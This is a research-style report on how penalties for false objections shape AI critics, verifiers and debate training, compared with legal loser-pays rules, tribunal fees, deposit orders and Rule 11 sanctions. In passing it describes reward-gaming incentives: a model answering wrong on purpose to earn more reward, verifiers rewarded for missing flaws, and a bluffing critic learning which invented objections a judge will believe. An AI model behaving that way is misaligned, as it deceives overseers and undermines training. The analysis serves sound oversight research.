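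The unchanged accuracy suggests that the penalty had no large chilling effect, but it does not rule one out. Accuracy could also stay the same if missed flaws increased and false alarms fell by a similar amount. The meta-verifier would not detect the increase, because its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Missed flaws lower the verifier's reward only through R_score.

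Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to proposers that review their own work. Before this training, a proposer asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gives the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-review a weight of 0.24. A proposer that writes a worthless proof earns up to 0.24 for describing its errors accurately and nothing for calling the proof correct. One that writes a perfect proof and then invents a fatal flaw in it loses the 0.24.

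### Labeling proofs by majority vote

As the proofs got harder, mathematicians needed more and more time to score them. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
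4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

Suppose one check confirms a real flaw 80 percent of the time and an invented one 20 percent of the time. If the checks make independent mistakes, a majority of five confirms a real flaw 94 percent of the time and an invented one 6 percent of the time. If an upheld objection earns a reward of 1, the workable penalties range from 0.25 to 4 with one check and from about 0.06 to 16 with five. Repeated checks by one model will share some mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

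This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures. The procedure is better at removing invented flaws than at finding missed ones. If all n analyses miss a subtle error, the proof gets a label of 1, and training rewards the verifier for missing that error again.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a verifier in a similar way, with a meta-verifier that rewards each analysis for agreeing with expert findings. The system reviews each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight reviews, so one invented flaw is enough to reject a sound proof. The system scored 82.1 on a version of the F1 measure, which combines the two kinds of error, and did substantially better than GPT-5.5.

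### Multiplying the rewards or separating them

With a multiplied reward, a critic that is still learning gets no reward when its verdict is wrong, so it learns nothing from the quality of its explanation. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in critics that check whether an image matches its description.

When these critics reject an image, they draw a box around the part they identify as wrong. Their score is the area this box shares with a labeled box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes have an area of 100 and they overlap by 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A critic that objects to the wrong part of the image scores 0. No AI model judges the critic's explanation, so the critic cannot earn reward by making it persuasive.

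Zhang and colleagues compared a multiplied reward with separate training tasks, in which some examples rewarded only the verdict and others only the box. Separate tasks did slightly better. One model's accuracy on an image-checking test rose from 0.654 before training to 0.671 with the multiplied reward and 0.680 with separate tasks. Another model's accuracy rose from 0.650 to 0.661 and 0.668, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call the advantage of separate tasks substantial, but it is less than one percentage point for both models. Training with written explanations, which a small language model compared to the correct ones, worked about as well as training with boxes.

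Separate tasks are at a disadvantage in deterring false objections because the box is rewarded only on images that really are wrong. A critic that rejects a good image is penalized only for its verdict, regardless of which part of the image it objects to.

### Testing one claimed failure at a time

The experiment closest to debate is *RLAC*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The proposer writes a short biography or a program, the critic must name one specific failure in it, and an outside validator checks whether the failure is real. If it is, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. If it is not, the critic gets 0 and the proposer gets 1. The reward is constant-sum, as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, but it does not depend on a judge that the critic could persuade.

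For a biography, the critic names a sentence and a false claim in it. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, so the critic cannot win by inventing a quotation, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For a program, the critic supplies an input, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. In one example, a drawing program was supposed to keep the existing picture when it enlarged the canvas. Before training, the critic tried an empty canvas, which could not show whether the program kept the picture, but after training it tried a filled one, and the program erased the picture.

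The critic must always raise an objection, so a penalty for failed objections cannot make it stop objecting. It only has to pick the flaw that is most likely to be real. The drawback is that many of its objections are false once the proposer has improved. After 16 rounds of training on biographies, about 60 percent of the facts it challenged were true.

These false objections did little damage because the validator rejected them and the proposer kept its reward. Before any training, 61.9 percent of the facts in the biographies were correct, and training with the real validator raised this to 81.7 percent. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the figure was 60.7 percent.

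With a critic that did not learn, the share of correct facts in the proposer's biographies was even higher, at 82.5 percent, but only because the proposer had learned to write less. The biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 when the critic learned too. In the programming task, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42 to 34 percent over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39 percent.

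The critic names only one failure, so the experiment does not measure how many others it would have missed. In the best run on eight-sentence biographies, the biographies still contained about three false facts each at the end of training.

### Rewarding the right verdict

A critic can also lose reward because of what the proposer does with its advice. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics to comment on answers to mathematics problems, which a fixed proposer then revised. When the critic's reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the critic seldom led the proposer to spoil a correct answer, but it also helped fix few wrong ones. Another scheme gave a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for a correct answer that stayed correct and 0 if the revised answer was wrong. Under this scheme, the critic helped fix more answers but did not learn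 to leave correct ones alone.

The break-even rule helps explain the difference. Suppose an objection leads the proposer to fix 30 percent of wrong answers and spoil 30 percent of correct ones, and that the proposer changes nothing otherwise. If the critic earns 1 for every correct revised answer, objecting raises its expected reward when the original answer is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. Under the scheme with rewards of 1 and 0.2, the threshold falls to about 17 percent, because the critic loses only 0.2 when a correct answer is spoiled.

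Xi and colleagues found that under every indirect reward they tried, critics got better at judging correct answers and worse at judging incorrect ones, or the reverse. They therefore added a separate reward of 1 when the critic's verdict matches the answer key and 0 when it does not. A false alarm and a missed flaw both earn 0, so a critic cannot reliably score well by always objecting or never objecting. The researchers trained the critic on this reward first, then rewarded correct revised answers while keeping the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2.

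On a set of competition problems, a three-billion-parameter critic reached the right verdict 82.8 percent of the time, versus 69.3 percent for the best alternative method. The proposer's accuracy was 36.9 percent without a critic, 46.1 percent with the alternative and 48.6 percent with the new critic. The critic's verdict accuracy fell to 77.7 percent when Xi and colleagues removed both the second stage's verdict reward and a term that kept the critic close to its first-stage behavior. The method needs an answer key, as did the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained on true labels.

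### Penalizing the proposer for giving in

False objections pay less if the proposer stands by its correct answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to do this on multiple-choice science questions. The model answers, receives a standard message that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. The reward depends on how the answer changes:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
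|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1.0 |

These weights reward changes in answers rather than objections, which come from fixed templates. But the weights do set a threshold for giving in to an objection. If only two answers are plausible, the model should switch when it thinks the new one is more than 59 percent likely to be right, compared with 50 percent if it were rewarded only for a correct final answer.

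A model that could plan ahead would also have a reason to get the first answer wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a correct one receives more reward than two correct ones. Xu and colleagues limit this risk by training mainly on the second answer. First-answer accuracy changed by three percentage points or less in all their tests.

After training, the smaller of the two models fixed 16.5 percent of answers to chemistry questions, up from 1 percent, but also spoiled 6 percent, up from 1.5 percent. Its final accuracy rose from 53 to 61 percent. Both models spoiled more answers after training on all three sets of questions, despite the heavy penalty.

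Most of this increase seems to come from a separate module that chooses the final answer after the exchange. Xu and colleagues added the parts of their system to the larger model one at a time and averaged the results over the three sets of questions:

| System | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward for how the answer changes | 7.5% | 3.3% |
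| With the unequal weights | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| With the final-answer module | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The unequal weights reduced the number of correct answers the model made wrong by about a third, while preventing very few corrections. Another test found that the size of the penalty for leaving an answer wrong also mattered. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of answers fixed from 3.5 to 5.1 percent. At 0.4, the model fixed far fewer answers and made more correct ones wrong, apparently because it had begun to change its answers indiscriminately.

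### The missing test in debate

A limited search found no 2026 experiment that directly penalizes false objections in debate training. Apart from the word limit, Kenton and colleagues add only one penalty for critics, which replaces the whole reward with −1 when a critic's private reasoning is in the wrong format. The solver and auditor experiment penalizes false alarms, but it uses tests rather than a judge to decide who is right.

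The experiments with other kinds of critics differ in who checks the objection and in how well they measure missed flaws.

| Experiment | What lowers the reward | Who checks | Were missed flaws measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Invented bugs and trivial complaints, through lower ratings | Programmers who know the inserted bug | Yes, on known bugs |
| Shao and colleagues | A cited flaw that is not real | A model trained on mathematicians' ratings | Only as part of overall accuracy |
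| Zhang and colleagues | A box in the wrong place, or a wrong verdict | A formula and labeled images | Only as part of overall accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | A claimed failure that is not real | Wikipedia or a test run | No, only the errors left in the final work |
| Xi and colleagues | A wrong verdict in either direction | An answer key | Yes, during training |
| Xu and colleagues | Spoiling a correct answer, which costs the proposer | A check of each answer's correctness | Not applicable, since no critic learns |

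To work in a constant-sum debate, DeepSeek's method would need to reward the critic for agreeing with correct solutions. Suppose a designer multiplied the critic's share of the votes by a rating of whether its objection was real. An invented flaw that won one vote in eight would earn 0.125 × 0 = 0, but a critic that agreed with a correct solution would win no votes and also earn 0. The critic would therefore have no reason to stop inventing flaws, even though it gained nothing from them. In DeepSeek's experiment, a verifier that correctly passes a sound proof earns 1, so it is deterred by the prospect of losing that reward.

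The designer would also need a checker that the critic cannot easily fool. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings, but such ratings may not exist for the work that debate is meant to supervise. Elasky and colleagues suggest auditing a small labeled sample before relying on debate, to see whether the critic judges better than the judge does alone. A designer could use the same sample to test critics trained with several penalty sizes, counting the false alarms and missed flaws at each size, including flaws that are hard for the checker to confirm.

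## Loser-pays rules and the claims people bring

None of the debate experiments compares penalties of different sizes. But lawmakers have changed what people owe when they lose in court, and researchers have compared the claims brought under the old and new rules. Most of these changes involved the English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' legal costs. Because that rule also relieves winners of their own costs, studies of it do not measure the effect of a penalty alone.

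### Florida's malpractice rule

In 1980, Florida adopted the English rule for medical malpractice suits. The state's medical association had lobbied for the rule, hoping to discourage weak claims, but by 1985 it wanted the rule repealed. Doctors who won often could not collect from patients who had no money. One doctor who lost had to pay a multimillion-dollar bill for the patient's lawyers. The legislature repealed the rule that year.

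*The English Rule for Allocating Legal Costs* (Snyder and Hughes, 1990) used insurers' records to compare malpractice claims under a loser-pays rule with claims from before and after it. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) looked at trials and settlements in the same data.

| | American rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the patient dropped | 44% | 54% |
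| Claims that went to trial | 11% | 6% |
| Trials the patient won | 11% | 22% |
| Average award when the patient won | $216,000 | $321,000 |
| Average settlement | $74,000 | $94,000 |

(The amounts are adjusted for inflation.)

More patients dropped their claims under the rule, and those who continued did better. Hughes and Snyder argue that the claims that remained when the two sides decided whether to settle must have been stronger, because nothing else explains both results. Defense costs per case rose by about $13,000 in cases that went to trial and about $8,000 in cases that settled, in 1980 dollars.

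Hughes and Snyder acknowledge a less favorable explanation, that higher legal costs may have driven away small claims regardless of merit. Settlements under $10,000 fell from 49 to 37 percent of all settlements. Some of the missing settlements were probably payments to get rid of baseless claims, but a patient's sound claim for $8,000 would have disappeared from the records in the same way.

### What a higher success rate can hide

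The difficulty is a selection problem. Researchers see results only for the claims that people chose to pursue, and the rule affects that choice.

Suppose 100 people have claims. Sixty of the claims are weak, with a 10 percent chance of success, and 40 are strong, with a 50 percent chance. Two different rules could have these effects:

| | Weak claims brought | Strong claims brought | Success rate |
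|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 40 | 26% |
| Rule A | 30 | 40 | 33% |
| Rule B | 15 | 30 | 37% |

Rule A deters only weak claims. Claims succeed more often under rule B, but it also deters a quarter of the people with strong claims. Someone who sees only the last column would prefer rule B.

A loser-pays rule can raise the success rate at trial even when it deters nobody, because it also affects which cases settle. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) models a defendant who knows the chance of losing and a plaintiff who does not. The plaintiff makes one settlement offer, and the defendants most likely to lose accept it.

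Suppose the defendant's chance of losing is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 90 percent, the award is 100, and a trial costs each side 20. Under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, defendants settle if their chance of losing is above 50 percent, and plaintiffs win 40 percent of the cases that go to trial. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, the plaintiff demands more, and defendants settle only if their chance of losing is above about 61 percent. Plaintiffs then win 46 percent of trials, even though the same people bring the same claims under both rules.

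How much a loser-pays rule deters people can also depend on their wealth, not just the strength of their claims. Alaska has long had a mild version, under which a defendant who wins at trial recovers 30 percent of its legal fees. The Alaska Judicial Council concluded in 1995, from interviews with lawyers, that the rule discouraged middle-income people from bringing weak suits, but not poor people, who had little to lose. This is only the lawyers' impression, but it fits the Florida doctors' complaint.

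### A second look at Florida

Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, studied Florida again with more data, using about 6,000 malpractice suits that patients had filed in court and not dropped, from claims closed between 1976 and 1989. They also found that patients won more often at trial under the English rule, in 25 percent of trials compared with 17 percent without it.

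Helland and Yoon calculated how much selection could have distorted the results. Of the suits that patients did not drop, 25.8 percent went to trial under the English rule and 20.5 percent under the American rule. If the English rule only adds trials, about one in five English-rule trials would otherwise have settled. Nobody can tell which ones, so they considered two extremes. They first assumed the extra trials produced the largest awards and removed the top fifth of awards. They then assumed the extra trials produced the smallest awards and removed the bottom fifth.

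The median award under the American rule was about $225,000 in 2011 dollars. Under the English rule it was between $335,000 and $685,000, depending on which fifth was removed, so the extra trials cannot explain the whole increase. The average award was $570,000 under the American rule and between $421,000 and $1.17 million under the English rule, so it may have risen or fallen.

Average settlements also rose, even in the least favorable case. That result became inconclusive when Helland and Yoon let the rule affect which suits patients dropped as well as which ones settled. *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, the 2017 published version, reports higher settlements as its main finding.

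The two teams disagree about whether the rule made patients drop more claims. Snyder and Hughes found that it did, but Helland and Yoon, who looked only at claims filed in court, found that patients dropped slightly fewer under the English rule, 33 percent compared with 36 percent. When Helland and Yoon added unfiled claims and used the earlier study's dates, patients still dropped fewer under the English rule, 50 percent compared with 58 percent. Snyder and Hughes took their 1970s claims from a separate database that is no longer available, which may explain some of the disagreement.

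The penalty might deter patients with weak claims from ever contacting an insurer, which would leave fewer weak claims to drop. Fewer drops therefore would not prove that the penalty had no effect. Neither study can test for this deterrence, because insurers' records begin when someone makes a claim and the bounds apply only to cases already in those records.

Patients clearly paid attention to the rule. Among those injured in 1984, filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before the state returned to the American rule in October. There had been a smaller rush before the switch to the English rule in 1980. The date of the injury normally determined which rule applied, but courts were somewhat flexible about this, and people apparently hoped that filing early would help.

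Claimants who hurried to keep the English rule in 1985 presumably expected to win. Including them would make claims under that rule look stronger, so Helland and Yoon left out injuries from the year before each change. The main remaining weakness is that they compare Florida only with itself at different times. The state also changed its rules on lawyers' contingency fees in 1986 and shared liability in 1987, and either change could have affected the later cases.

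### Capping the penalty in an English court

In England and Wales, the High Court handles larger intellectual property disputes, and the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court handles simpler and cheaper ones. Both followed the English rule, but in October 2010 the smaller court limited the costs a winner could recover to £50,000 for the trial on liability and £25,000 for any later hearing on damages. The High Court set no such limit, so Helmers and colleagues could use it for comparison.

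In theory, a cap can either encourage or discourage claims, because it lowers both what a losing plaintiff owes and what a winning plaintiff recovers. The net effect depends on which side spends more. This table gives the lowest chance of winning at which a plaintiff would go to trial for an award of 200 if the parties can't settle.

| | American rule | Cap of 50 | Uncapped English rule |
|---|---|---|---|
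| Plaintiff spends 50, defendant spends 150 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Plaintiff spends 150, defendant spends 50 | 75% | 67% | 50% |

In the first row, a small company sues a large one. Without a cap, the small company risks 200 to win 200, and most of that risk comes from the other side's spending. The cap reduces the possible loss to 100. In the second row, the plaintiff has the larger legal bill, and the cap mainly reduces the legal costs the plaintiff recovers if it wins.

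Helmers and colleagues examined more than 2,000 paper case files from 2007 to 2013. Between 2010 and 2011, patent cases rose from 8 to 25 in the smaller court and from 43 to 84 in the High Court, where the increase was partly due to a wave of disputes between technology companies. In the data for the whole period, patent filings in the smaller court rose by about 65 percent relative to the High Court after the cap.

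Trademark, copyright and other cases in the smaller court showed no clear increase overall. This fits the idea that the cap caused the change, because patent cases cost more and the cap was more likely to matter in them. Helmers and colleagues also tested false start dates for the cap, one a year earlier and one a year later, and found no jump in patent filings at either date.

Who brought the additional cases is less clear. The increase in patent filings appears to have come from small and medium-sized plaintiffs when compared with the High Court, but from large plaintiffs when compared with other kinds of cases in the same court. There were too few patent cases to determine which is right.

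Small plaintiffs also won less often after the cap, as the model predicts when a cap brings in more cases. But the main estimate is a fall of 116 percentage points, which is impossible, so at most the direction is informative. The estimated fall was much smaller when the analysis did not adjust for which cases settled. Small plaintiffs settled more often, but the increase was statistically significant only when Helmers and colleagues left out cases from 2013, many of which were still pending. Large plaintiffs hired smaller law firms, which suggests that they spent less.

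Other changes could explain some of these results. The smaller court introduced several procedural reforms between 2010 and 2013, including a £500,000 limit on damages. Helmers and colleagues think this limit had little effect because the average patent case was worth less than half that amount. Plaintiffs might also have moved cases from the High Court to benefit from the cap. Transfers between the courts remained rare, and judges could send back a case that was in the wrong court, but plaintiffs could still have changed where they first filed.

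This study comes closest to showing claims that people had previously not filed. Researchers can't observe a claim that a penalty deters, but such claims may appear when a court reduces the penalty. If the extra cases did not come from the High Court, many were probably disputes that people would otherwise have abandoned or settled privately. The study doesn't show how many of these claims were sound. The lower success rate suggests that the new claims were weaker on average, but more settlement would also lower the success rate at trial.

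The cap may have worked partly by removing a small risk of a very large bill. In the 17 patent cases for which Helmers and colleagues had figures, costs awards in the smaller court averaged £37,000, and the court applied the cap in only two. Someone who could afford to lose £37,000 might not sue if losing could cost several times as much. These 17 cases may not be typical, though, because most parties agreed on costs privately.

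English courts have kept this approach but adjusted the amounts. By 2024 the caps were £60,000 and £30,000 (Khan, 2024, *Are my legal fees recoverable in IP litigation?*). The law firm Potter Clarkson's *Tackling unpredictability in legal costs* describes a newer cap of £500,000 for mid-sized patent disputes on a faster High Court track.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which rule each person faces. Coursey and Stanley (1988) had pairs of students at the University of Wyoming bargain over tokens that they could exchange for cash. If a pair ran out of time, a random draw representing an uncertain court divided the tokens, and the pair paid a fine worth 40 percent of them, representing the cost of a trial. Some pairs split the fine equally, as under the American rule. In others, whoever received the smaller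 share of the tokens paid the whole fine, as under the English rule.

Pairs settled more often when the loser paid the whole fine. This version made the draw a bigger gamble, so risk-averse students had more reason to settle. But both students knew the odds of the draw, so neither had private information or a reason to be overconfident. In real disputes, private information and overconfidence can make the English rule reduce settlement. A later experiment by McCabe and Inglis found less settlement when the loser paid, so laboratory experiments have found effects in both directions.

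Rowe and Anderson (1996) studied a more one-sided change, using hypothetical civil rights cases. In such cases, a losing defendant normally pays the plaintiff's fees, but a losing plaintiff rarely pays the defendant's. Under the rule they tested instead, a side that rejects a settlement offer and then does worse at trial pays the costs the other side incurred after the offer. This made plaintiffs willing to settle for significantly less. The participants had no money at stake, so the size of the effect may not be realistic.

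These experiments provide no evidence about claims that people never bring, because every participant started out in a dispute. An experiment could measure the chilling effect directly by giving each participant a claim of known strength and letting them choose not to bring it. The researcher could then count the sound claims that each rule deters.

### What carries over to AI critics

The legal evidence supports the prediction that people respond to what losing costs them. Florida patients rushed to file under the rule they preferred, and patent plaintiffs filed more cases when an English court limited their losses. The evidence that a penalty improves the quality of claims is weaker. Both Florida teams found higher success rates at trial, but neither could tell how many sound claims had disappeared.

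The sizes of these effects don't transfer to AI critics, partly because Florida's penalty was small compared with the stakes. In Helland and Yoon's data, the average award under the American rule was about $570,000 and the average defense cost at trial was about $60,000. If patients spent as much as doctors, the English rule raised the lowest chance of winning at which a trial was worthwhile from about 11 percent to about 17 percent. For a critic that starts with no penalty and earns nothing for silence, a penalty equal to its reward raises this threshold from 0 to 50 percent, and Florida's experience is a poor guide to such a large change. Patients may also fear bankruptcy or have a lawyer who is paid only after a win, and neither applies to a critic.

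A cap on the penalty helps a critic mainly when someone else can influence the penalty's size. If the penalty is proportional to the total time the proposer and judge spend on a failed objection, the proposer can discourage objections by writing very long rebuttals, much as a large company can discourage a small one from suing by hiring expensive lawyers. A cap or a fixed penalty for each failed objection limits this, but neither guarantees a penalty low enough for a critic to raise a sound but uncertain objection.

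The selection problem also applies to AI critics. If a penalty raises the share of objections the judge upholds, the critic may have stopped making baseless objections, or it may now report only the most obvious flaws. But a designer has an advantage over the Florida researchers, because a critic that stays silent can still leave a record. The designer can give the critic work with known flaws, have it state the probability of a flaw before it decides whether to object, and count the flaws it noticed but did not report.

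## Court sanctions, upfront fees and deterred valid claims

The best evidence that costs can deter valid claims comes from Britain's employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims about matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Filing a claim was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees. The fees lasted until July 2017, when the UK Supreme Court ruled them unlawful in a case brought by the trade union UNISON.

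### What tribunal fees did to claims

The judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) describes two levels of fee. A simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, cost a worker £160 to file and £230 for a hearing, or £390 in total. A more complex claim, such as one for unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £250 to file and £950 for a hearing, or £1,200 in total. If the worker won, the tribunal could order the employer to refund the fees. The government mainly wanted users to pay part of the tribunals' costs, but it also hoped to discourage weak claims.

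According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017), individual workers brought about 54,000 claims in the year before the fees and 18,000 in the first full year after them. The ministry estimated that the improving economy would have reduced claims by only about 8 percent.

Before introducing the fees, the government assumed that each £100 would reduce claims by 1 to 5 percent. On that assumption, a £390 fee would remove at most about 20 percent of simple claims, and a £1,200 fee at most about 60 percent of complex ones. In the first year, complex claims fell by 61 percent and simple claims by 69 percent. Simple claims probably fell further, despite the lower fee, because they are usually worth less.

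About 16 percent of complaints succeeded just before the fees began. The rate then fell to 12 percent and later recovered to about 13 percent. If the fees had deterred only claims that would have failed, the rate would have tripled to nearly half, because there would have been the same number of successes among a third as many claims.

The success rate alone cannot show how many sound claims the fees deterred. Claims were already failing more often before the fees were introduced. From May 2014, most workers also had to contact Acas, a free public conciliation service, before filing a claim, and some of those with strong claims presumably settled there. The ministry concluded that outcomes had not changed significantly. In court, the government accepted that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were now going ahead.

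The size of awards is more revealing. In 2012/13, 34 percent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000, but by 2015/16 only 8 percent did. Awards for unfair dismissal and other kinds of discrimination changed similarly. Only people with winning claims had received these small awards, so many people with similar claims must have settled or not brought them. The UK Supreme Court noted that some may have settled for less than their claims were worth because they could not afford the alternative.

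### Why a flat fee filters by size and wealth

Suppose a worker pays a fee F to bring a claim, has a probability p of winning an award V, and gets the fee back from the employer if the claim succeeds. Claiming is worthwhile if p is above F/(V + F). In practice, only about half of successful claimants received their full award, even after taking steps to enforce it, and about a third received nothing. If a winner has a 50 percent chance of receiving both the award and the refund, and otherwise receives nothing, the break-even probability doubles.

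| Award sought (fee of £390) | Break-even chance if employers always pay | Break-even chance if half of them pay |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 44% | 88% |
| £2,000 | 16% | 33% |
| £10,000 | 4% | 8% |

In the last column, a worker with an 80 percent chance of winning £500 does not bring a claim, while one with a 10 percent chance of winning £10,000 does. Some claims, such as those for rest breaks or a written statement of working terms, may win no money, so a worker who considers only the money would never pay a fee to bring one.

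Whether a fee deters a claim also depends on the claimant's wealth. Poorer workers could apply to have the fee reduced or waived, but not if they and their partner had £3,000 in savings, and a redundancy payment could put them over that limit. The government had expected at least 77 percent of claimants to get some help, but by 2016 only about 29 percent did. The Supreme Court considered a couple with two children, where both parents worked full-time on the minimum wage and one would have to pay £770 to bring a complex claim. By the government's reckoning, the family could afford a claim by going without new clothes, personal goods and social activities for about a month.

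If an AI critic's reward depends on how serious a flaw is, a flat deduction for every objection would also discourage it from reporting minor flaws. This is partly desirable, because checking trivial complaints wastes the judge's time. But a flaw that looks minor in one answer may recur in thousands, so a reward based on that one answer would understate the value of reporting it. The Supreme Court made a similar criticism of the government, which had set the fees without considering how the public benefits when workers enforce their rights.

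### Whether the fees prevented claims or only discouraged them

The Ministry of Justice replied that the fees had discouraged people from claiming, but that there was no conclusive evidence that they had prevented anyone from claiming. It pointed to the growth of conciliation. People took about 83,000 disputes to Acas in 2014/15, compared with about 78,000 taken to either Acas or a tribunal in the year before the fees. In a survey, 48 percent of workers who tried conciliation settled or said that Acas had helped them decide not to claim, and 34 percent went on to file. The ministry estimated that only 3,000 to 8,000 people a year gave up, saying they could not afford the fee.

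This is a reasonable argument that the fall in claims overstates the harm. However, contacting Acas had become compulsory, so the number of contacts doesn't show that conciliation was a good substitute. Even 8,000 abandoned claims would be a lot when individual workers were filing only about 18,000 a year. The estimate also leaves out workers who could afford the fee but thought the claim wasn't worth it, including some who said the fee was as large as the amount they were owed.

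The Supreme Court held that a fee can prevent access to justice by making a claim pointless to bring, even for someone who can afford the fee. The difference between discouraging an objection and preventing one matters even less for an AI critic, because if a penalty makes staying silent the better choice for the critic, the flaw goes unreported even though the critic was free to object.

### Deposits for claims that look weak

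The tribunals can also discourage weak claims more selectively, through deposit orders. Under *The Employment Tribunals (Constitution and Rules of Procedure) Regulations 2013* (2013), a judge who finds at an early hearing that an allegation has "little reasonable prospect of success" can require the worker to deposit up to £1,000 before continuing with it. The judge must first ask what the worker can afford. If the allegation later fails for substantially the reasons the judge gave, the worker forfeits the deposit and may also have to pay some of the employer's costs. Otherwise the tribunal refunds the deposit, even if the allegation fails for another reason. New procedural rules took effect in January 2025, but Guss and Jackson (2025) say they largely restate the old ones.

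In *Mr D Jackson v easyJet Airline Company Limited* (2026), for example, the judge dismissed the race discrimination claims because they had no reasonable prospect of success, then ordered deposits of £150 for each of several weak allegations of breach of contract and age discrimination. Two other age discrimination allegations went ahead without a deposit.

A deposit order combines a support-based penalty with an outcome-based one, because the worker loses money only if the judge finds the claim weak at an early hearing and it later fails for the same reason. Suppose the judge flags 70 percent of baseless claims as weak, but also 10 percent of sound ones. A flat fee would apply to every sound claim, while a deposit order would apply to one in ten, and those workers would get their money back if they won.

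The early assessment can be wrong. In a 2025 case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal cancelled a deposit order because the claim, about a dismissal and leave taken for childcare, clearly had some prospect of success. The deposit can also be too high. In *Ms A Hemdan v Ms Ishmail and Mr H Al-Megraby* (2016), a woman said her employers had brought her from Egypt and kept her in conditions amounting to slavery. She was living on about £125 a week when a judge set deposits of £75 for each of three allegations. The judge accepted that she would find it hard to pay but said this was the purpose of the order.

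The appeal tribunal disagreed. It said a deposit should warn people about a weak claim and give them a reason to reconsider, without making it impossible to continue. A claim that a judge considers weak early on may still succeed at trial, but a deposit the claimant can't pay ends the claim before anyone has heard the evidence.

Employers with weak defenses can also face deposit orders. Employment Cases Update's *Addison Lee v Afshar and others* (2024) describes deposits totalling £125,000 that a tribunal imposed on a car-hire company contesting its drivers' employment status after losing to other drivers on the same issue. In AI debate, a designer could likewise require a proposer to risk some of its reward on a rebuttal that the judge finds unconvincing.

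A designer could use deposits with a critic by having the judge give a preliminary opinion, with reasons, before the critic decides whether to continue. If the critic relied on a primality test that the judge did not understand, the critic would learn this and could explain the test better. But a bluffing critic would also learn which of its made-up objections the judge was likely to believe, so the designer would need to check whether the preliminary opinions helped honest critics more than dishonest ones.

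### Charging civil rights plaintiffs only for frivolous suits

Under the *Christiansburg* standard, a court decides at the end of a discrimination suit whether the losing plaintiff's claim was frivolous enough that the plaintiff should pay the defendant's legal fees. A losing defendant, however, ordinarily pays the plaintiff's fees. The U.S. Supreme Court treated them differently because the plaintiff is helping to enforce a policy that Congress considered of the highest priority, and the losing defendant has broken federal law.

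With an award of 100 and costs of 20 for each side, the break-even probability was 20 percent under the American rule and about 29 percent under the English rule. Under the *Christiansburg* rule, a plaintiff with a reasonable claim gains 100 by winning and loses 20 otherwise, so the break-even probability is about 17 percent. If the court would find the claim frivolous after a loss, the break-even probability is about 29 percent, as under the English rule. The rule therefore encourages reasonable claims and discourages frivolous ones, provided that courts can tell them apart.

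The Court later applied the same standard to third parties. In *Independent Federation of Flight Attendants v. Zipes*, a union had joined a discrimination case to protect its members' rights under their contract with the airline. The Court held that such a party should pay the plaintiffs' fees only if its intervention was frivolous. One reason was that third parties who feared these fees might stay out of the case and challenge the result in a separate suit. A penalty on AI critics could similarly delay objections if raising them later carries a smaller penalty, and by then the flaw may be harder to fix.

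### Mandatory sanctions under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers unsupported filings in all kinds of U.S. federal civil cases. Under the 1983 version, a lawyer who signed a filing certified that it had a basis in fact and law, as far as the lawyer could tell after a reasonable inquiry. A judge who found a violation had to impose a sanction, often payment of the other side's legal fees. This was a support-based penalty, since a lawyer could lose a case without violating the rule.

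Critics argued that the rule was especially hard on civil rights plaintiffs. These plaintiffs often have to sue before they can see the employer's or government's records, and they sometimes rely on legal arguments that no court has accepted yet. A lawyer who fears a sanction may turn such cases away. In response to the criticism, a committee of federal judges and lawyers asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to study the rule.

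The main reply to these critics comes from a survey of federal trial judges that Wiggins, Willging and Stienstra reported in *Rule 11* in 1991. Of the 583 judges who answered, 80 percent thought the rule's overall effect was positive, and only 5 percent said that it had impeded the development of the law. But judges see only the cases that people file, so they are poorly placed to notice a chilling effect. Counts of sanctions have the same limitation. They can show whether judges sanction civil rights plaintiffs more often than others, but not how many such plaintiffs never found a lawyer.

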